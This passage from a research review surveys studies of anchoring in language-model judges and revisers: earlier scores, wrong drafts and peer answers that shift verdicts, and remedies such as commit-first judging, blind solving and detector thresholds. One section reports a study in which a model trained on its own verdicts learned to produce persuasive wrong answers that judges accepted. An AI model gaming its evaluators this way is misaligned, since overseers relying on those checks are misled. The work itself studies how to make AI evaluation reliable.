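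A third condition mentioned the revision but gave no score. The experiment made 100 calls for each combination of model, text, condition and randomness setting, with four randomness settings in all. Of the 192,000 attempted evaluations, 185,271 gave a usable score. The table compares the condition that included an earlier score with the one that added no information. The effect size is Cohen's d, the difference in average score divided by the typical spread of the scores.

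| Judge | Change in score | Effect size | Change in pass rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.706 | 0.44 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | 0.67 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | 0.25 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | 0.71 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | 0.51 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | 0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | 0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | 0.02 | +4.2 |

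Seven of the eight judges gave significantly lower scores, with effect sizes from 0.09 to 0.71. Model size did not predict resistance within the Llama family, and the two strongest commercial models had the largest drops in score. The number of calls makes the averages precise for these 20 texts, but they are a small sample of what judges read.

It is less clear that the cause was a pull toward the earlier number. Every earlier score was a failing one, so the experiment cannot distinguish that pull from general harshness toward a text that has already failed. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1's average score was 5.00 with no added information, 4.80 when the prompt mentioned a revision, and 4.36 when it included an earlier score. It made almost no difference whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9, although an anchor of 1.0 should lower the average more. The probability of a 5 fell from 93%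 to almost zero, and nearly all of it moved to 4. On a summarization task, by contrast, higher earlier scores led GPT-4.1 to give higher scores. A judge might reasonably infer from a failing score that someone had found a fault, so models treating earlier judgments as evidence could explain the results at least as well as insufficient adjustment does.

Kapetanovic and colleagues' second experiment most closely resembles a model revising a draft. It used 441 marketing messages that people had labeled as compliant, drifting or prohibited. Llama-3-8B had mislabeled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 labeled 21.6% of those correctly without seeing Llama's label, but 11.3% when it saw the wrong label. For the 219 messages that Llama had labeled correctly, the researchers supplied a false earlier label. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, and it switched to the false label on 17 of the 167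 messages it had labeled correctly by itself.

### Warnings and step-by-step reasoning

The same study tested two remedies that leave the earlier judgment in view. One was a prompt to analyze each criterion separately before deciding, and the other was a warning to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision notes. On one summarization task, an earlier score lowered GPT-4.1's rating by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, 0.63 with step-by-step analysis and 0.46 with the warning, so neither remedy reduced the effect there.

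The results were better on the marketing messages. The first two number columns cover messages that Llama had mislabeled, and the last two cover those it had labeled correctly.

| Prompt | Right, no earlier label | Right, Llama's wrong label shown | Right, no earlier label | Right, false label shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.6% | 11.3% | 76.3% | 68.5% |
| Step-by-step | 36.9% | 22.5% | 68.0% | 62.6% |
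| Warning | 29.7% | 22.5% | 74.4% | 74.4% |

With the warning, false labels no longer lowered accuracy on the second group, and only 7 of 163 right answers changed to the false label. Both remedies also doubled the share of Llama's errors that GPT-4.1 corrected when it saw the label, but it corrected even more with the same instructions and no label. Step-by-step analysis made GPT-4.1 less accurate on the second group whether or not it saw a label. Every label shown was wrong, so these figures don't measure how many right labels a warning would lead a model to reject.

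According to Kapetanovic and colleagues, *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) found that neither step-by-step reasoning nor an instruction to ignore the anchor fully removed the anchor's effect on estimation tasks.

Telling a model to ignore something can also make it overcorrect. Jhang gave models 90 everyday situations and asked how likely an outcome was. When the prompt revealed that the outcome had happened but told the model to set that aside, GPT-6.1-Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to give lower probabilities than when they didn't know the outcome. Claude's estimates were 3.9 points higher without the instruction, so the instruction had an effect, but it did not restore the answer Claude would have given without knowing the outcome. Jhang did not establish why the models overcorrected.

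### Longer reasoning

If anchoring came from a hasty first impression, more thinking should weaken it. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested this with seven models from four families, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1. The models chose options on a numbered scale in 30 management scenarios, five of them about anchoring, with reasoning limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. The anchoring score is the average shift toward the anchor as a fraction of the scale's length.

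The anchors shifted answers by an average of 16% of the scale, in the expected direction for every model. More reasoning did not reliably reduce anchoring or any of the five other biases in the study. Across all six biases, reasoning models were no less biased than matched models that answered without reasoning.

The amount of reasoning the models did not closely follow the limits. Claude used an average of 437 tokens at the lowest positive limit and 620 at the highest. GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every positive limit, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest one. In this study, a few hundred to a few thousand tokens of reasoning did not remove anchoring from the tasks. The study did not test the much longer reasoning that the higher limits allowed, and its five anchoring scenarios are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

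Other studies have found less anchoring in reasoning models. These models had the lowest rates in tests by Huang and colleagues, who concluded that reasoning was the best remedy they tried, though none eliminated the effect. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) simulated price negotiations in which sellers tried to anchor buyers, and Jhang reports that reasoning models were less susceptible there too. But DeepSeek-R1 and the large Qwen3 model differ from the smaller models in Huang and colleagues' table in size and training as well as in reasoning. Kraishan's comparisons for Claude and GPT-5.1 avoid this problem by switching reasoning on and off in the same model.

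Reasoning can help when it leads to a calculation that determines the answer. It helps less when the model uses the anchor in its argument, as some of Gong and colleagues' revisers did with wrong drafts.

### Restating the anchor and giving several estimates

Kraishan also added a line to the anchoring scenarios telling the model to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This reduced anchoring in all five scenarios and in five of the seven models. The average reduction was only 0.015, about a tenth of the original effect, and was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

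Asking for several estimates is meant to make a model consider values farther from the anchor. Jhang had models give five estimates with weights and took the weighted average. When the prompt described the anchor as the output of an unrelated random-number generator, Qwen3-8B's anchoring index fell from 0.946 to 0.338, but gpt-oss-120b's rose from 0.039 to 0.197. Claude Sonnet 5.5's did not change significantly. The five estimates come from a single response, so each can depend on those before it, unlike estimates from five separate people.

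Asking for several weighted estimates can also reduce accuracy when there is no anchor. On probability problems, four models had an average error of 5.1 percentage points when they answered directly and 10.5 when they used this method. Prompting them to work through the arithmetic reduced the error to 0.8.

### From irrelevant numbers to drafts

Numerical anchors affect a model much less when it already knows the answer. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), gpt-oss-120B had a median anchoring index of exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions and 0.90 to 1.01 on questions about invented quantities. The paper points out that an anchor is the only information available about an invented quantity, so using it as the estimate may be rational. Jhang found similar results for newer models. GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 barely responded to random anchors, and in a trial run GPT-6.1-Sol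 and Gemini 3.8 Flash already knew so many of the answers that Jhang dropped the planned significance tests of anchoring for those two models.

Wrong drafts can mislead even strong models on questions they can answer, since such drafts overturned answers that Gong and colleagues' revisers got right alone. Confidence may explain part of the difference. Owusu and colleagues summarize earlier work by Owusu and Feldman, which found that models with low confidence remain susceptible to anchors even when they are accurate. A reviser that gets a question right two times out of three may have similarly low confidence, but this is a conjecture because Gong and colleagues did not measure confidence.

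Unlike a slot-machine result, a draft can include a plausible argument, and such arguments made wrong answers more persuasive in Ni's experiment. Studies of irrelevant numbers may therefore underestimate how much a wrong draft influences the model revising it. But a shift toward a draft is weaker evidence of bias than a shift toward an irrelevant number, because a draft is often worth following.

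The same difference limits what we can learn from these studies about remedies. A model loses nothing by ignoring a slot machine's output, but a warning strong enough to stop it from being misled by bad drafts could also stop it from using good ones. Testing this would require giving the warning with both right and wrong drafts, in realistic proportions.

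## Making the reviser answer before it uses the draft

Even with a warning, the model must still decide how much to rely on the draft while looking at it. Another remedy is to make the model produce its own answer before it uses the draft. The most striking result comes from using Qwen3-4B as a judge. It accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when the prompt told it to recompute the solution before judging, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer first. Revisers have not shown the same benefit, possibly because of the rules on how they can use their first answer.

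### Three procedures

Commit-first has three steps:

1. The model receives the question and the draft together.
2. It writes its own answer in a fixed form, such as a line that starts with "My answer:", before it makes any comparison.
3. It accepts the draft only if the two answers match.

In the letter problem, a judge that has written 624 must reject a draft that gives 312, however convincing the draft's working looks.

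Blind solving uses the same test, but in the second step the model solves the problem without seeing the draft. The model or a program then compares the two answers.

In the third procedure, the model also starts by answering the question without seeing the draft. It then reads the draft and gives a final answer, which may differ from its first. In commit-first and blind solving, by contrast, the first answer determines the outcome.

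Whether a model can change its first answer after seeing the draft matters more for a reviser than for a judge, because a judge only has to accept or reject the draft, while a reviser has to return an answer. If a reviser keeps the draft's answer only when it matches its own, it always returns its own answer. The draft then can't mislead the reviser or correct it, and is useful only for showing where the two models disagree. If the reviser can change its first answer, the draft can help it fix an error but may also lead it to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

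### Precedents

Psychologists study changes of mind by having people make a choice, giving them more information and letting them choose again. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, adapted this design for language models. They point out that experimenters can compare a model's second choice with and without access to its first, which they can't do with people because people remember what they chose.

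Solomon Asch showed in 1951 that people often abandon a correct judgment when a unanimous group contradicts them. Hussain and Nielbo (2026) trace their work to this finding in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*.

The closest precursor among language-model methods is reference-guided judging, in which the judge compares a candidate with a reference answer. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) credit this framework to Zheng and colleagues (2023) and use the judge's own answer as the reference. Across 11 judge models and 21 tasks, they found only a weak link between how well a model answered questions and how well it judged other models' answers. With ordinary step-by-step judging, every judge overestimated the share of correct answers, by 11 to 22 percentage points on average. Using the judge's own answer as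 a reference raised the correlation between answering and judging performance by an average of 0.35.

In Chain-of-Verification (Dhuliawala et al.), a model checks its own draft in a similar way. It writes questions to check the draft's claims, and in the factored version it answers them without seeing the draft.

### A judge that commits first

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou tested judges on wrong answers that training had made unusually persuasive. Qwen3-4B answered GSM8K questions, judged its own answers without a reference answer, and then trained to prefer the ones it had accepted over the ones it had rejected. After two rounds, it accepted 93.8% of its answers to the 1,319 test questions, up from 71.6%, while its accuracy stayed near 20%. The larger Qwen3-14B accepted 76.6% of the wrong answers in one run, and 55.2% got past a panel of judges from three model families that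 all had to agree.

The table shows how often Qwen3-4B accepted wrong answers under four procedures.

| Procedure | Wrong answers accepted | Questions in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Score the answer shown | 90.6% | 1,319 |
| Recompute, and reject if uncertain | 71.9% | 128 |
| Commit-first, with the answer in view | 1.2% | 128 |
| Blind solving | 1.0% | 1,319 |

About 90 of the 128 answers in the smaller test were wrong, so 1.2% of them is roughly one answer. The committing judge's own answer was right 97% of the time. Blind solving also accepted 97% of right answers, so its low error rate did not come from rejecting everything.

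Llama-3.1-8B, a judge from a second model family, showed the same pattern. When it simply scored the answers it saw, it accepted right answers only 8 percentage points more often than wrong ones. When it committed to its own answer first, the gap grew to 91 points, and it accepted 3.5% of wrong answers.

Zhou concludes that the model must commit to its own answer but that the candidate can stay in view. The commit-first result does show that hiding the candidate is unnecessary on these problems, but the order of steps may not explain the whole difference from the recompute prompt. The ordinary judge had to return two scores and an explanation within 256 tokens. If the recomputing judge kept that format, it had little room to solve the problem as instructed. The committing judge probably had more room. Qwen3-4B got only about 21% of the same kind of question right when a terse format suppressed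 its reasoning, so a model that commits to the right answer 97% of the time has probably worked through the problem. Part of the improvement may therefore come from doing the calculation at all.

Blind solving also worked as a training signal. Zhou repeated the training but rewarded Qwen3-4B's answers only when they matched a blind solution. Across three runs, this reward accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers. With the ordinary judge as the reward, the false-positive rate on the same 128 questions rose from 65% to 89%. Training with the blind-solving reward avoided teaching the model to be persuasive, but accuracy stayed about the same, so the model did not learn more mathematics.

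The results held when Gemma-3-12B wrote the answers. Training the model against its own verdicts raised its acceptance rate in three of five runs without raising accuracy. Qwen3-4B accepted 62% and 64% of the wrong answers from two of those runs when it scored them directly, but only 0.5% and 1.0% when it solved the problems without seeing them. The two conditions explicitly differed in effort, since the blind solver had reasoning switched on and a limit of 2,048 tokens.

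### A ceiling on false positives

Simple logic accounts for much of the improvement. Suppose that a judge writes its own answer and accepts a candidate only if the two match exactly. If the candidate is wrong and the judge accepts it, the judge's own answer must be the same wrong answer. It follows that the judge can't accept wrong candidates more often than it gets those questions wrong itself:

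false-positive rate ≤ 1 − solving accuracy,

where the solving accuracy is for the questions on which the candidate is wrong.

Zhou reports that Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems without seeing a candidate answer, so a judge that worked independently would accept at most 7% of wrong answers. The recomputing judge accepted 71.9%. Zhou treats the difference of 64.9 percentage points as a measure of anchoring. Under the same assumptions, at least 2 × 0.649² = 0.84 nats of information, or 1.2 bits, passed from the candidate answer into the judge's own solution.

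This interpretation assumes that the recomputing judge solved each problem and accepted a candidate only when the answers matched. A judge that ignored the instruction and scored the candidates directly would also exceed the ceiling. The excess is good evidence that the verdicts depended on the candidates, but it doesn't show at which step they influenced the judge.

Predicting the ceiling from blind accuracy also assumes that the judge's written answer doesn't depend on the candidate. Blind solving guarantees this. With commit-first, the judge can see the candidate while it writes, so the candidate could influence its answer, although Zhou's judge seems to have been little affected.

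The judge's accuracy must also be measured on the questions where the draft is wrong. Its average over a whole test can overstate that accuracy, because questions that one model gets wrong tend to be hard for others too. This makes little difference in Zhou's smaller test, where about 70% of the candidates were wrong. Even if all the judge's errors fell on those questions, the ceiling would rise only to 0.07 ÷ 0.70 = 10%. It could matter a great deal when most drafts are right. If 90% of drafts are right and the judge is right on 93% of all questions, its errors could all fall among the 10% of questions with wrong drafts, and the ceiling would be 0.07 ÷ 0.10 = 70%.

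How close a judge comes to its ceiling depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. In Zhou's blind-solving test, Qwen3-4B was wrong on about 7% of problems but accepted only about 1% of wrong answers, so most of its errors differed from the candidate's. If both models misread a question in the same way, they will agree on a wrong answer, and matching can't detect the error. Matching also rejects every right answer that the judge fails to reach itself.

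### When the judge's own answer is wrong

Zhou's code experiment shows the effect of using a judge that is too weak for the task. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 LiveCodeBench problems, and various judges selected among them. The gap in the table is the share of selected programs that the judge accepted minus the share that passed the hidden tests.

| Judge | Ordinary judging | After committing to a solution |
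|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.588 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.378 | 0.227 |

Committing to its own solution first helped the 8-billion-parameter judge but made the 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse. Most of the smaller judge's solutions were wrong, so it was usually comparing programs against a wrong answer. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B had gaps of 0.308 and 0.225 after committing, which suggests little further gain beyond 8 billion parameters.

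Even for the 8B judge, the remaining gap is far larger than in the GSM8K tests. One likely reason is that two correct programs can differ in almost every line, so the judge can't rely on an exact match. The judges committed to a sketch of an algorithm and then scored the candidate against it, so the candidate could still influence the verdict. Requiring a complete, runnable program instead made little difference: the gaps were 0.664 for the 1.7B judge and 0.231 for the 8B judge.

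In a follow-up with much stronger models, *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 write solutions to four small Python tasks in 12 rounds of eight programs. The two best-scoring programs from each round became the starting point for the next. Half of the score came from tests available during the search and half from Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. Gozel then counted how many of the 96 programs scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed separate hidden tests.

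Two tasks were too easy to produce such programs, so the table gives counts only for the other two, with two runs in each condition. The remedy, which Gozel calls commit-first, is blind solving in this report's terms because the judge solved each task before it saw any candidates.

| Task | Ordinary judging | After blind solving | Judge's own solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping or touching intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 | Right |
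| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 | Wrong |

On the first task, the winning programs also merged intervals that did not touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The ordinary judge found the faulty line, described what it did and cited it as a reason for a perfect score. The judge no longer rewarded the error when it had its own correct solution to compare against.

On the second task, the judge's solution accepted badly formed text it should have rejected, and the search favored programs with similar faults. In one of the two runs, the final programs passed 66.7% of the hidden checks, the same as the judge's score, while the evaluator rated them at 0.99. The other run recovered to 95.8%.

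The success on intervals was less secure than the zeros suggest. In a separate check, Opus solved that task in only one of three attempts. Each run used a single stored solution, so another run could have started with a wrong one. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the task all three times, and as an ordinary judge it overrated only 4 of 96 programs. Neither model ever solved the duration task. Gozel therefore recommends having a prospective judge attempt the tasks first and scoring its answers with tests it has not seen. The evidence comes from only four tasks, but the check is cheap, at about 15 pence for Opus.

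Strong judges can also rely too heavily on a wrong solution they are given. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and three other models on 1,151 marked physics answers. On a scale where 1 is the full mark, their average marking error was about 0.04 to 0.12 with a correct solution or none, and 0.29 to 0.60 with a deliberately false one. The models gave some right answers almost no marks because those answers differed from the false solution.

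Few people who build judges seem to use either binding procedure. Gozel, who is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, examined 24 default judge configurations in eight popular software frameworks. None had the judge commit to its own answer before comparing it with the candidate. Nine told the judge to work out the problem with the candidate in view, using wording that had spread from a common source and still contained the original typo.

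### First answers that the model can change

Gong and colleagues tested the third procedure on revisers. The model first answered from the evidence alone, and the researchers recorded and scored that answer. It then received the teammate's draft with the same instruction as in their main experiment, to review its answer and either change or repeat it. Answering first did not protect the revisers on any of the four question-answering benchmarks. Right drafts still helped, but wrong drafts still led models away from what the evidence supported. In the vast majority of cases where a reviser could answer a question alone but got it wrong with the draft, the wrong draft had overturned its first answer.

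Their appendix reports a related experiment with GPT-4o-mini as the reviser. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged drafts that looked wrong, and GPT-4o-mini reworked only those questions. The rest kept their original answers. The table shows the resulting scores on each whole benchmark, in percent.

| Treatment of flagged questions | BIRD | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 53.9 | 74.2 |
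| Hide the draft | 46.0 | 55.3 | 73.0 |
| Answer first, then review the draft | 43.3 | 55.8 | 75.9 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 40.7 | 53.5 | 74.6 |

Answering first and then reading the draft changed the score by −2.7, +0.5 and +2.9 points compared with hiding the draft, and all three confidence intervals include zero. On BIRD, the difference is four questions out of 150. The test was small, with 61, 37 and 20 flagged questions, and it mixed good drafts with bad ones. On 2WikiMultihopQA, 65% of the flagged drafts were right, which may be why reading them looked slightly better there. The results don't rule out a modest benefit, but the differences are far smaller than the fall from 71.9% to 1.2% in Zhou's judge.

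One explanation is that Zhou's judge had to stand by its first answer, while Gong and colleagues' revisers could drop theirs. The designs offer some support for this. The revisers wrote their first answers before seeing any draft, so those answers were at least as independent as those of Zhou's judge, which could see the candidate answer as it wrote. If independence were enough, the revisers should have resisted wrong drafts.

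This is an inference that neither study tested directly. The studies differ in models, tasks and roles. Zhou measured whether a judge accepted wrong answers to school mathematics problems that it could nearly always solve. Gong and colleagues measured revisers' final answers to questions about documents and databases, on which the revisers' first answers were less reliable. A direct test would collect one set of first answers from a model, then hold the model to them in one condition and let it revise them in the other.

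Such a test would need to measure the help that drafts give as well as the harm from wrong ones, because a binding rule removes both by construction. Judging by Gong and colleagues' main results, holding GPT-4o-mini to its own answers would have lowered its score on 2WikiMultihopQA by about 22 points, while doing the same with GLM-5 would have raised its score on BIRD by about 13.

In Li and colleagues' MedQA experiment, models also abandoned first answers they were allowed to revise. Keeping a first answer visible can matter as much as having the model write one. Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city, then gave it advice from a fictional second model with a stated accuracy. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first choice and 32.5% of the time when the researchers had replaced that choice with "xx". In *Silent Dissent*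 (2026), Qwen3.5-4B gave in to a majority on 8% of questions when its earlier answer was visible and on 89% when it was hidden. But a Llama model in the same study gave in less often when its answer was hidden, so keeping the answer visible doesn't reliably protect it. Gong and colleagues' published template for the review step has fields for the teammate's reasoning and answer but none for the reviser's own, so their revisers may have had no first answer to refer to unless it remained in the conversation.

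A prompt that makes a model keep more of its right answers can also make it keep more of its wrong ones, so Hussain and Nielbo measured both preservation of right answers and correction of wrong ones in 23 open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered alone and then answered again after reading that several peers agreed on a different answer. Five of the prompts asked for an immediate answer, and whenever one of them significantly raised preservation, it significantly lowered correction. The researchers had written one of the five to avoid this tradeoff by telling the model to decide on the merits, but on MMLU it raised preservation by 4.9 points and lowered correction by 10.7.

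A sixth prompt showed the peers' answer but told the model to work through the question before answering. The table compares this prompt with Reflection, the strongest of the earlier prompts. Changes are in percentage points.

| Prompt and questions | Change in preservation | Change in correction |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection, MMLU | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Reasoning first, MMLU subjects with answers that can be worked out | +7.2 | +9.6 |
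| Reasoning first, MMLU subjects that depend on recall | +0.9 | −1.3 |
| Reasoning first, GPQA | +4.7 | −10.0 |
| Reasoning first, SimpleQA (factual recall) | +5.9 | −7.3 |

Working out the answer first improved both rates only in subjects such as mathematics and physics, where a calculation can give the model evidence that doesn't come from its peers. GPQA questions can also involve long derivations, but these models averaged only 36.9% on GPQA and seldom completed the derivations correctly. Hussain and Nielbo divided the MMLU subjects after seeing the pattern across benchmarks, so the finding needs a fresh test. An independent rater did agree with their division on 56 of the 57 subjects.

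This offers a second explanation for the difference between Zhou's results and Gong and colleagues'. GSM8K problems can be worked out, and Zhou's judge could nearly always solve them. Perhaps a first answer doesn't need to be binding if it rests on a reliable calculation. The two explanations are compatible, but the first implies that a system should compare answers by rule, while the second implies that a model with a sound derivation can remain free to change its answer.

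### Work without a single right answer

A report or a summary has no single answer to match. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, propose that a judge commit to its evidence instead. Their method, Proof-Before-Preference, has three steps:

1. The judge writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of each text, with quotations to support them. It may not yet state a preference, and it can't edit the notes later.
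2. It gives each text a score from 0 to 5 on every criterion, using only those notes.
3. It adds up the scores to rank the texts, and its explanation must refer to the notes.

They tested Proof-Before-Preference on pairs of summaries of the same document. In most tests, one language model had written both summaries, so they differed little in quality. Labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older summarizing program. The judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each gave a verdict after seeing the labels the wrong way round, then saw the correct labels. Judges that gave a direct verdict changed it in 76–85% of cases. Judges that followed the four criteria without fixing their notes first did no better, at 76–82%. Judges that used Proof-Before-Preference changed their verdict in 5–22% of cases.

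Much of this stability comes from ties. Without labels, judges using the method declared 82–94% of pairs equal, which left few preferences to reverse. The ties were mostly reasonable, since two people who compared 100 of the pairs marked 94 and 92 as ties. But Proof-Before-Preference did more than encourage ties, because its rate of ties barely changed once the correct labels appeared. Judges that followed the criteria without fixed notes declared 71–84% of pairs equal without labels but only 8–22% with the correct ones.

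Proof-Before-Preference also resisted persuasive style, which is closer to the problem a fluent draft poses. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, direct verdicts shifted toward it by 4 to 11 percentage points. Verdicts that followed the criteria without fixed notes shifted by 9 to 14 points. With Proof-Before-Preference, the shift was 2 points or less. A list of criteria may therefore increase the bias if the judge can fill it in to suit a preference it already has.

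The evidence for this method is weaker than for commit-first on mathematics. Tapwal and colleagues used small models as judges and report no confidence intervals. Some of the labeling results are also hard to interpret. Direct judges tended to prefer the same summary whether its label was right or reversed, so they were not simply following the labels. The main limitation is that the experiments tested whether a judge's preference between two finished texts was stable and involved no revision. A reviser could adapt the method by listing the facts and sources a report needs before opening the draft, but that would be a new procedure with its own risks, such as a list that omits something the draft got right. For open-ended work, Zhou suggests that a judge could instead commit to a scoring rubric or a set of executable tests, but leaves both for future research.

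## Choosing when the reviser should see a draft, and which parts

A reviser that writes its own answer first can still replace it with a wrong one from the draft. A system can guard against this by controlling what the reviser sees, for example by hiding drafts that are probably wrong.

### When removing a draft pays

Hiding a wrong draft protects the reviser, but hiding a right one takes away help. Let *G* be the average gain in accuracy from removing a wrong draft and *L* the average loss from removing a right one. Suppose that a detector flags suspect drafts, and that a share *p* of the flagged drafts really are wrong. This share is the detector's precision. Removing the flagged drafts changes average accuracy on those questions by

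p × G − (1 − p) × L,

which is positive when p is greater than L ÷ (L + G).

Gong and colleagues applied this rule to GPT-4o-mini revising its own drafts. On BIRD, the database task, removing a wrong draft gained 10.9 points and removing a right one lost 20.7, so the break-even precision is 20.7 ÷ (20.7 + 10.9), or about 66%. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it is 25.4 ÷ (25.4 + 1.7), or about 94%. There, GPT-4o-mini could answer few of the questions whose drafts were wrong, so removing those drafts gained little. The table's MuSiQue figures for *L* and the break-even point follow from their other results.

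| Benchmark | G | L | Break-even precision | Precision of a real detector | Change in score with that detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 10.9 | 20.7 | 66% | 91.8% | +6.0 |
| MuSiQue | 6.7 | 18.9 | 74% | 81.1% | +1.4 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 1.7 | 25.4 | 94% | 35.0% | −1.2 |

The values of *G* and *L* come from tests in which the researchers already knew which drafts were wrong. The last two columns come from a more realistic test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged the drafts that looked wrong. Hiding the flagged drafts raised the score on the two benchmarks where Gemini's precision was above the break-even point and lowered the score on the third, as the rule predicts. All three changes are small compared with the uncertainty. On BIRD, rerunning the same reviser on the flagged questions raised the score by 4.7 points, so hiding the drafts may not explain the whole gain of 6.0.

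Gemini's precision on 2WikiMultihopQA was low mostly because few drafts were wrong. It flagged 12.5% of the correct drafts there (13 of 104), not much more than the 8.6% on BIRD (5 of 58). But only 16 drafts were wrong, and it caught 7 of them, so 13 of its 20 flags were false alarms. A detector that works well on a weak model's drafts can therefore do harm when a better model writes them.

The 94% figure is also uncertain, because *G* is estimated from those 16 wrong drafts. In another run on the same questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 1.4 points lower without the wrong drafts than with them. If *G* is negative, removing drafts can't raise the score, however precise the detector is.

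A stronger reviser can work with a less precise detector of wrong drafts. When Gong and colleagues hid every BIRD draft from GLM-5, its accuracy rose by 12.7 points. Hiding every draft is equivalent to using a detector that flags them all, and 61% of the drafts were wrong, so the detector's precision would be 61%. GLM-5's break-even precision must therefore be below 61%.

Even a perfect detector of wrong answers would sometimes remove a useful draft, since some drafts with wrong answers help the aggregator, the model that reads the drafts and answers. Yang and colleagues compared two rules for removing at most one of five drafts before the aggregator read them. The first was based on which drafts had right answers. The second used repeated trials to estimate how each draft affected the aggregator, and it scored 1.61 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 2.25). About 89% of that advantage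 came from sets in which all five drafts were wrong, so the first rule had no basis for choosing between them. The rules did equally well in 256 of the 262 sets that mixed right and wrong drafts.

The better rule is only a research tool, because scoring its trials requires knowing the right answer. Yang and colleagues' trained selector did not significantly beat random removal, and neither did two simpler methods, choosing by surface features of the text and asking a model to judge the drafts.

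### Passing on part of a draft

A reviser might benefit from a draft's useful work without seeing its conclusion. Gong and colleagues tested this along with several kinds of warning, again knowing where the errors were. The reviser received one of five versions:

- the original draft;
- the draft with a note that it might contain errors;
- the draft with a warning that named its wrong answer and the evidence against it;
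- the draft with a similar warning that cited an invented answer and invented evidence;
- the draft's reasoning without the final answer line.

The warning that correctly located the error helped most, and its benefit was significant on both BIRD (p = 0.003) and MuSiQue (p = 0.016). The general note helped less, and the warning with a false location did not help. The reviser therefore seems to have used the details of the correct warning rather than just becoming more careful.

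That warning is hard to produce. It rules out the draft's answer and points to the relevant evidence, so a model that could write it might be able to answer the question itself. When Gong and colleagues relied on Gemini to flag errors instead of using known errors, a repair method based on a judge model raised the BIRD score by only 0.7 points.

Removing the answer line helped less than the correct warning, possibly because the remaining reasoning still revealed the answer. When Li and colleagues passed on the answer without the reasoning, the receiver corrected fewer of its errors.

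Yang and colleagues tested both parts by replacing a draft's answer, its reasoning or both with neutral text. On Omni-MATH-2, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the combined effect of the answer and the reasoning was 8.1 points lower than the sum of their separate effects. On JEEBench, which uses questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, there was no clear difference. These results give no reason to think that the two parts are most useful together, but each condition was run only once. The experiment also does not show which part a system should pass to the reviser.

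Improving the drafts may be easier than filtering them. The drafts in Yang and colleagues' main experiment stated an answer before any reasoning. On 240 problems that the drafting model, Gemma-4-31B, could solve alone, 52.0% of such drafts were wrong. Asking for the reasoning first reduced this to 32.5%.

A first model can also pass on what it has found and leave the solution to the second. *Scrouting* (2026) describes a system for fixing software in which a small model explores the code and writes a structured handoff. A test environment checks the handoff's claims about how to reproduce the fault, and the system then chooses a stronger model to write the fix. Most of the benefit came from the handoff, and less from the choice of model. This approach gives the second model facts that a program can check, without a proposed solution that could narrow its choices. However, the evaluation was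 not designed to measure anchoring, so it does not show that a handoff causes less anchoring than a draft fix.

### A fresh session or a different model

A model that reviews its own work in the same conversation can see all the reasoning that led to it. A fresh session removes that history, and a different model may also notice different errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested both options on 30 Korean texts by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. The reviewers listed errors but did not revise the texts.

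Song scored each review with F1, which combines precision (the share of reported errors that match planted ones) and recall (the share of planted errors that the review found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

If a review reports four errors and two of them are among the five planted ones, its precision is 50%, its recall is 40% and its F1 is 44%. The table gives averages over all usable reviews. The reviewer saw only the text, except in the two same-session conditions.

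| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, same session | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Claude, second review in the same session | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Claude, fresh session | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |

The difference between a fresh session and the same session was not significant. Neither was GPT-5.4's lead over a fresh session of Claude. Only the second review in the same session differed significantly from the fresh session, and it was worse.

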